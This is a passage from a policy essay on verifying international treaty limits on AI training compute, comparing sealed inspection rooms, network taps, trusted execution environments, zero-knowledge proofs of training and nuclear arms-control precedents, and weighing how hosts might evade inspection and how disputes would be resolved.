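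*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that if an inspector tolerates small differences, a dishonest host might be able to forge records that pass the test without doing the work. The alternative is to fix the order of operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. For one common way of dividing a large model between chips, however, the available fixed-order settings cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent, and someone would have to write new software.

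Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya presents the overall plan as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Cankaya and colleagues say their tap still needs testing in hardware. Their simulation of it processed about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one 100-gigabit link, but other researchers have built a similar traffic-cleaning device that is fast enough. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

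Basic practical questions are also open, such as how to power the sealed room without letting secrets leak out. The whole hall has the same problem, because a host could bypass the taps by signaling to its own chips by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers can keep such channels below a kilobit per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out of the hall. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because even a few bits about the host's secrets could matter.

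### Leaks through deliberate faults

The rule that nothing leaves the room until the computers agree creates another way to leak information. The inspector's computers can see the host's secrets, and their software could be written to return a wrong result in certain cases, for instance whenever the run's total was above 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The comparison would then fail, no verdict would come out, and the inspector outside would learn something from the missing verdict.

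Cankaya counts one bit of information for each deliberate fault, which is too low if the inspector can see which check failed. Suppose the room outputs a separate result for each of 300 checks and the two sides tolerate one fault. The inspector's computers can then fail any one of the 300 checks or none, which gives them 301 possible messages, or about eight bits. As in the earlier halving example, eight bits could be enough to determine the run's compute to within about 7 percent. If the two sides tolerate up to three faults, there are about 4.5 million possible messages, or 22 bits.

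The room could avoid most of this by giving one answer for the whole batch, so that a fault would reveal only that something went wrong. But an accidental fault would also spoil the batch, and each rerun would give the inspector's computers another chance to send a bit.

The two sides therefore need to agree on a fault budget, the number of failed comparisons they will tolerate in a given period before investigating. Cankaya doesn't suggest a figure. Tests on honest equipment would show how often the computers disagree by accident, and hardware failures alone seem unlikely to use up much of the budget. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 that imply one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 4,200 chip-hours of checking would have about an 8 percent chance of being interrupted. The hall would have about 72 interruptions in a month, and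 the host would have to explain the resulting gaps in its records.

A budget also weakens the statistics. If one of 300 checks fails and nobody can explain why, the record it tested may be false. The inspector can then rule out only that more than about 1.6 percent of the records are false, and would need about 473 checks to bring that limit back down to 1 percent.

The host can also abuse faults. If its computers are about to confirm a damaging verdict, it can block the verdict by making them return a wrong result. The third party's computers would show which side's result differs from the other two, provided that both sides trust the third party. Otherwise, each side will begin the investigation by blaming the other's equipment. Cankaya leaves the investigation to the negotiators, but they would have to settle the procedure before the first fault, because afterwards each side will know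 which rules favor it.

### A shared data centre or a guarded cluster

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the checking to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The host's data centre would produce the commitments, using either the privacy features of its chips or special network equipment. The host would later encrypt the underlying data and send it to the neutral site. Computers there would check it against the commitments, run the agreed tests and release the results.

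The best argument for a neutral site is that one site can serve many halls. The parties could therefore afford to guard it extremely well, and the host would not need a room full of foreign computers in each of its classified buildings. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. They also say that research is still needed to produce a realistic plan for the neutral site.

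Only the result should reach the inspector. But the host has to send its secrets out of its building to the neutral site, where computers have to decrypt them, so their protection depends entirely on that site's security. The parties also have to decide again whose chips to use. Harack and colleagues rely on joint inspection and constant monitoring of the hardware, and the parties could add Cankaya's separate groups of computers.

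One version of the scheme locks a finished model with two keys, one from each side, so the host can't use it until it has passed the checks. That would give the host a strong reason to cooperate. It would also let a rival delay a military's new model by withholding its key, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to that. A more useful idea for a military is a data centre in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the host moved it to a secret location. Harack and colleagues suggest researching this.

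*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a simpler option, a small "trusted cluster" that both sides help secure. The inspector supplies and operates the chips and guards them against tampering, so it can trust the results. To prevent leaks, the host controls the space around the cluster, where it blocks radio signals and unapproved cables, supervises the operators, searches them when they leave and limits how much information comes out. If the host knows which tests the inspector will run, it can also predict part of the output and check that nothing unexpected has been added.

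This arrangement needs only one set of computers. The host can't veto the verdict, and no disagreement between machines can hold it up. For a single yes or no about a compute total, it looks easier to build than Cankaya's room. Its weakness is that the inspector's operators work beside the host's secrets. Even if the host searches them at the door, they might remember what they saw, or someone might have bribed the guards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the host already takes similar risks with its own staff. But few militaries would regard a rival's engineers as a similar risk, so the host would probably insist that the cluster run without human operators.

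### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs code privately, would do the checking on the training chips themselves. When the area starts up, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An inspector who has read the software and knows its fingerprint can then confirm remotely that the chip is running that software, without seeing the data.

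In the best case, both sides would agree on a short program that counts operations and stops at the limit, and every chip in the hall would have to prove that it was running that program. This would require no sealed room and no repeated work. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that commercial demand is a big advantage of this approach. Nvidia's H100 already has a mode that provides this kind of proof, and companies including Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs that use protected hardware to assure customers that nobody can read their data. A treaty could therefore use technology that companies are already paying to improve.

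The host has the chips in its own building. Companies designed these protections mainly against malicious software. A state with a laboratory can attach probes to the wires between a processor and its memory and try to extract the keys. It might also get help from the manufacturer, since anyone with access to the manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid statement for a chip that doesn't exist. China would have little reason to believe a statement about a Pentagon hall if it relied on an American company's keys. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

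The signed statements can also miss work, because one chip can run several protected areas that cannot detect each other, and the host could start a second one without the counting program. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips that diverts 1 percent of its capacity. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations in about four months. In the 5,000-chip hall, 1 percent over 30 days is 1.3 × 10²³ operations, the same amount that 300 clean checks leave unexplained. Unlike random checks, signed statements put no upper limit on the hidden share unless something else accounts for every chip.

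A working system would reveal the software's fingerprint and the hardware and firmware versions. The timing and volume of the chip's traffic could reveal more. Performance counters are a particular problem for a compute limit, because they would be useful for measuring the work, but researchers have shown that they can expose secrets from inside the protected area.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

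With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could avoid showing its data to anyone else's computers. The host would calculate a proof that its committed records followed the agreed rules, and the inspector would check the proof on any computer it liked. The proof's security would come from mathematics, so neither side would need to trust the machine that produced it.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. Most existing systems prove one pass of text through a trained model or one step of training.

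| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of 2,048 tokens through a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a limited form of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

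The zkLLM pass takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in well under a second. Random sampling makes proofs practical for answering requests, since one chip could produce 300 of them in less than three days. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself, so proving a 30-day run would occupy the same hall for about 41,000 years.

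*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these systems, avoids the computation needed to prove the training by proving only how well the finished model performs. The host commits to the model, the inspector then chooses some text, and the host proves how well the model predicts it. The model's parameters stay secret, but its architecture has to be public. The proof takes little computation because the amount doesn't depend on how long the training took. For the same reason, the method can't verify a compute limit, since a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and one trained with 10²⁶ could produce equally valid proofs.

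Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the best case for proving the training itself. Before the run, the host commits to its data, its starting parameters and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, it commits to intermediate results, while taps record fingerprints of the traffic between servers. The inspector then picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The host repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the chosen numbers match the commitments and were computed correctly. If the inspector picks 4,605 numbers, the sampling formula gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the numbers in the step.

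Each proof also updates a running count of operations. Capping that count is almost exactly what a compute treaty needs. For a model with 100 billion parameters that processes 5 million tokens per step, each step adds 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the host could prove about 3.3 million steps, and no valid proof would exist for the next one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips have to do arithmetic in a fixed order. They expect producing the proofs to cost a fraction of a percent more. They think a working version is possible in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification.

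These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates how to correct the parameters. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated this for a model with even a million parameters. That presumably refers to proofs in the chips' own number formats, since the paper also cites older systems that handle larger models with simplified arithmetic. If proving the backward pass is impractical, the whole scheme will need a new design.

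The scheme doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It also may not suit the Pentagon's plan, which starts with a company's finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is closer to that case and describes proofs that a host followed an agreed fine-tuning procedure without skipping or reordering any updates. The proofs reveal fingerprints, the agreed budgets and whether the run obeyed the policy, but they cover only a restricted kind of fine-tuning.

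The proposal from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would reveal the number of layers in the model and its approximate scale. As they describe it, the running count is also public, so the inspector would see the exact total. A military host would want to hide the count in a cryptographic commitment and prove only that it stayed below the limit, which zero-knowledge proofs can do in principle.

The proofs would replace the sealed room, but the inspector would still need the tap. Without it, the host could invent a consistent set of records for a small run that never took place, while the chips worked on something else. The scheme's strongest version uses a physical tap that the inspector owns. Nobody has yet built a fast enough tap with an open design, or worked out how to match the traffic the tap records to the numbers in the proof. Even with a working tap, the proof would cover only the run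 the host declared. The inspector would need meters or other evidence to show that the same chips hadn't also done a second run.

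## Judging what a passing result proves

Suppose two states agree to limit training to 10²⁵ FLOP, and at the end of June the device in a military hall with 5,000 chips shows a green light. If the device works and nobody has tampered with it, the inspector knows that those chips did no more than 10²⁵ operations of training in June. But the treaty also covers the state's other buildings and other months. A host could break the limit in at least four ways without turning the light red.

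| What the host does | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Starts the run before June or finishes it afterwards | A running total that carries over from one period to the next |
| Does part of the run on other computers | Chip registers, satellites, spies, and checks on the cables leaving the hall |
| Starts from a model whose earlier training it has not declared | A record for every model that the chips load |
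| Presents one large run as several small ones | Records that link each model to its parent, and a treaty that adds them together |

A more accurate meter would not help with any of these.

### Undeclared computers

Suppose that before the measurement, the inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the host is breaking the limit, and that a cheating host is equally likely to use the declared hall or a hidden one. The device detects 95 percent of violations in the declared hall and wrongly shows red 1 percent of the time. After a green light, the chance that the host is cheating falls from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. A device that detected every violation in the declared hall would lower it only to 5.3 percent. Suppose instead that the inspector keeps the original device, and that intelligence services with a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden hall have found none. A green light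 then lowers the chance of cheating to 3 percent.

Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on the facilities that states declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under such agreements. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to declared ones, and the agency learned only after the 1991 Gulf War how close Iraq had come to a weapon. It then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but the work is slow. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states under the stronger rules to determine whether they had any undeclared nuclear activities.

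In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness. A green light is evidence of correctness. The IAEA had access to any place at any time to check completeness in South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons. A military still competing with the inspector's country won't offer that access.

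The inspector would therefore have to look for hidden halls from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were all in one place and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they could reach 10²⁵ operations in seven hours. The chips are probably scattered, but a host would need only a small share of them.

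| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | Good, but not certain if the host hides them |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | Good if the host does not hide them |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 29 days | Poor |
| 100 | 8 years | 290 days | Very poor; they fit in a 12-metre container |

The times are based on 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 percent utilisation. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who base their estimate of the smallest data centre that satellites can detect on a single test of an image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can presumably detect smaller ones.

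A treaty could make the search easier. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied a database of 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar intelligence-gathering, and seven that forbade concealment. All were in bilateral treaties, so an American-Chinese agreement would have good precedents for both kinds of clause.

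### Custody of a warhead and of a model

If the reference was genuine, a template match shows that an object was the right type when the inspectors measured it. If nobody watches the object afterwards, the host can put a dummy in its container and send the dummy to be dismantled. The match counts towards disarmament only if the inspectors keep the warhead in sight or under seal until the host destroys it.

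Past treaties never tracked individual warheads. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that would. Each time the host moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry to its database and sends the other side a commitment to that entry. Each commitment is chained to the previous one so that nobody can rewrite the history. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change followed the treaty's rules, for instance that the warhead did not go to a forbidden site. The other side can later challenge the host to reveal selected entries. To fake a history, the host would have to keep it consistent for years with everything that satellites and spies observed.

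The passport can only be as accurate as the database behind it. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries keep good records of their warheads for their own safety, because losing track of one would be dangerous. A data centre's operators have less reason to track old copies of a model so carefully.

Nobody can have custody of a model the way inspectors can have custody of a warhead. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies over many chips and saves more as it runs. Even if a host deleted every copy, it could not prove that it had, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

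Inspectors could, however, have custody of the model's history through the chain of fingerprints that carries a running total from one training session to the next. Copying the model does not damage this record, because identical copies have the same fingerprint and the same history. But the host could take a copy to an undeclared hall and train it further. If the host brought the result back, the device would find no entry for it and refuse it. If the result stayed in the undeclared hall, the record would show nothing unusual, so custody of a model also depends on finding hidden computers.

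Inspectors could at least make sure a declared hall contains no undeclared model when a run starts. Cankaya describes a method in which an inspector fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A machine that had secretly kept a model would not have room for all the random data. Wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. The experiments are at an early stage, and nobody has yet shown that an inspector can tell from the response time whether a machine fetched the data from its neighbour.

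### A run happens once

If inspectors doubt a warhead measurement, they can repeat it the next day or the next year. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the object will still be giving off nearly the same radiation. Inspectors can't measure a training run again after it ends unless somebody kept records. The electricity has already been used, and although inspectors can count the finished model's parameters, they can't tell from the model how many tokens the chips processed to set them.

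In Cankaya's design, the host stores the data behind the fingerprints, including any that could incriminate it. Destroying that data would count as a failed check, but the inspector would not learn what it contained, and an honest host that lost a storage rack in a fire would look just as guilty. Keeping a second copy elsewhere in the host's building, under both sides' seals, would be an inexpensive safeguard.

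The two sides will disagree about how long to keep the records. Cankaya sees a benefit in keeping them for a long time, because inspectors could re-examine old data with better software and a cheat would have to guess what that software might detect. But Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that the host has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems as well as present ones. A sensible treaty would set a deadline for the inspector to raise any challenge, after which the host could destroy the records.

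### Is a total worth certifying?

Cankaya's main objection to a compute limit is that total compute reveals too little about whether a state is complying with the rules that matter. Cankaya's examples of such rules include keeping models' reasoning readable by humans, approving models before anyone uses them, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Counting operations would not help detect it, since a model needs about as many to write a page of propaganda as a page of any other text. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every calculation.

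The reply is that a treaty does not have to contain all those rules, and that two rivals are more likely to agree on one number. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections. The narrow treaty was worth having, but both countries went on testing underground for decades, which is roughly what Cankaya would predict for a narrow AI treaty.

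Daley defends compute as a warning sign. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power and coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished. A state that learns of its rival's run in time can prepare for the result, even if it can't tell how capable the model will be. A coarse compute total is enough for that purpose, and it reveals far less than a record of every calculation.

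Cankaya is right that a total cannot show that a state is using AI responsibly, but it can show that the state kept a promise about a total. The objection is stronger when applied to the evidence behind the answer. A host that falsifies its logs can make any total look legal, and inspectors may need details of individual calculations to catch it. The barrier could keep those details inside and release only a yes or no. But the host would still have to let the device collect them, so a coarse answer doesn't always spare it intrusive measurement.

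### Better algorithms and an old limit

A fixed limit also becomes less meaningful over time, because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, that number would fall to 10²⁴ in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. 1,000 hidden chips could then train it in 29 days instead of 290. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden computers will become impractical before any other part of enforcement does.

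*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on one capability scale and estimates how fast capability rose at a fixed compute budget. The estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The range is wide because algorithmic progress is hard to separate from everything else that has changed.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One is the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. If later improvements work the same way, developers held below a treaty's limit on training runs would benefit less from them, and the limit would stay effective for longer than an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold progress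 a year suggests. The evidence is partly extrapolation, so I would not want a treaty to depend on it.

The latest figures, however, show faster improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Both rates reflect larger training runs as well as better algorithms. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the acceleration a one-off. Even if it was, a limit negotiated in 2025 would already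 look out of date.

Negotiators could limit the loss itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, the same measure in another form, as a basis for shared safety standards among AI developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

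A limit on loss has further drawbacks for a secret military model. The inspector could measure the loss only once the model existed, and the host could present a weaker model in its place. A test on public text would also miss most of what the model had learned from intelligence reports. A rival could also learn from the result how good the model was, which is probably what the host most wants to hide. A compute limit that falls each year on a schedule written into the treaty seems more practical, though the schedule would still be a guess about future algorithms.

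### Would a military let the device in?

Baker's answer is yes, provided that engineers first develop inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price, and that states start with a limited system they can later expand. Baker argues that the remaining difficulties would then be no worse than ones that nuclear states have already accepted.

The record is better than one might expect. Besides the disclosure of nuclear bases, Baker cites New START, under which the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. States with secret centrifuge designs accepted cameras and inspectors close to the machines. Baker also quotes an IAEA history according to which nobody had substantiated a leak of the agency's confidential inspection data since 1970. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that, under the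 INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

But in all these cases the host could keep the secret under a cover or behind a wall, whereas an information barrier has to receive the secret data. Mayhew and colleagues report that, after decades of research, no treaty has used any of the systems for verifying warheads. The Los Alamos measurement of a real pit in 2000 remained a demonstration. So Baker's history is good evidence that a military might accept an electricity meter outside the hall, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a tap on cables that carry its model.

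The politics have also worsened since Baker wrote. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and none of the American-Russian inspection systems in Baker's comparison still operates. This suggests that the two governments with the most practice at inspecting each other no longer want to do it. It is little evidence of whether a device can protect secrets, because New START never involved an information barrier.

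Barnett expects that some states may refuse to include the chips in their military data centres, and that leaders would accept intrusive inspections only if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Daley says the leading state has little reason to join if it expects its lead to be decisive, because warning its rival would give up part of that advantage. Daley also describes a vicious circle that starts when the host restricts data because it fears what a rival could infer. Domestic opponents of the treaty then point to the resulting uncertainty, and the inspector's government demands more data.

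If a treaty exempted military halls, a state could move a forbidden run into one, so green lights in the commercial halls would prove very little until the treaty covered the military ones too. Negotiators might still be tempted to begin with commercial halls and add military ones later. Nuclear inspections grew in stages like this, from research reactors to all declared nuclear plants, and from intermediate-range missiles to long-range ones.

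A military would probably also ask for a way to suspend inspections in a crisis. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, let either side suspend almost the whole inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces. This made sense for missiles because dispersal makes them harder to destroy without increasing their number. In a data centre, however, the host might want to use the weeks without inspection to train a large model.

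### When the light is red

Suppose a treaty covers 20 halls and each gets an answer every month, or 240 answers a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, two or three compliant halls a year would get a red light. If only one answer in 1,000 involves a real violation and the device catches 95 percent of those, a red light is right about 9 percent of the time. A second red light from an independent measurement would raise that to about 90 percent.

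An inspector can easily take a second measurement of a warhead, but for a training run they need either a second set of meters that was running throughout or a spare device to reprocess the stored readings. The spare device would expose a fault in the first processor but not in the meters. If both devices used the same wrong figure for utilisation, both would show red, and the second result would not reveal the error.

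A failed check doesn't show whether the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The device won't deter anyone if the host can always blame a malfunction, but the treaty will soon collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of steps, each revealing more, that must end in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya leaves the steps to the negotiators. For a compute limit, they might be as follows.

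1. Both sides test the device and meters with a known workload, which reveals nothing about the run.
2. A spare device processes the stored readings again.
3. The device reveals whether the total was more than, say, 1.5 times the limit.
4. The host explains the reading in private and opens the records for a few periods that the inspector chooses.
5. Inspectors enter the hall while the host keeps the chips switched off.

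Asking about the size of the excess gives the inspector another bit of information, but it also separates trivial violations from serious ones. Mayhew and colleagues note that arms control verification aims to detect a significant violation with acceptable probability, and that each state decides for itself what "significant" and "acceptable" mean. A run 2 percent over the limit would hardly change the military balance. The two sides should still agree in advance on the threshold for a serious violation, because a host that gets a red light will argue for a higher one.

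The early steps should start automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states rarely use their right to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose that anomalies in compute data trigger inspections without anyone having to make an accusation. This would also make the first steps less insulting to the host, which is likely to be honest.

Mayhew and colleagues argue that states should raise suspected violations early and confidentially, because positions harden once a dispute is public. They draw this lesson from the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after its joint commission for disputes could not resolve the two sides' accusations against each other.

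There may be little time for this. If the device reports once a month, a host could finish an oversized run and copy the model before the light turns red. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that escalate, for example from stricter inspections to losing access to the other side's markets. More frequent reports would reveal more about the pace of the host's work, but a continuous alarm that stayed silent until a run crossed the limit would avoid most of that. If the alarm comes too late, ordering the host to delete the model won't be enough, because nobody can verify the deletion. Barnett recommends monitoring the developer's computers to check that nobody is using the model. A military would find that much harder to accept than a limit on training.
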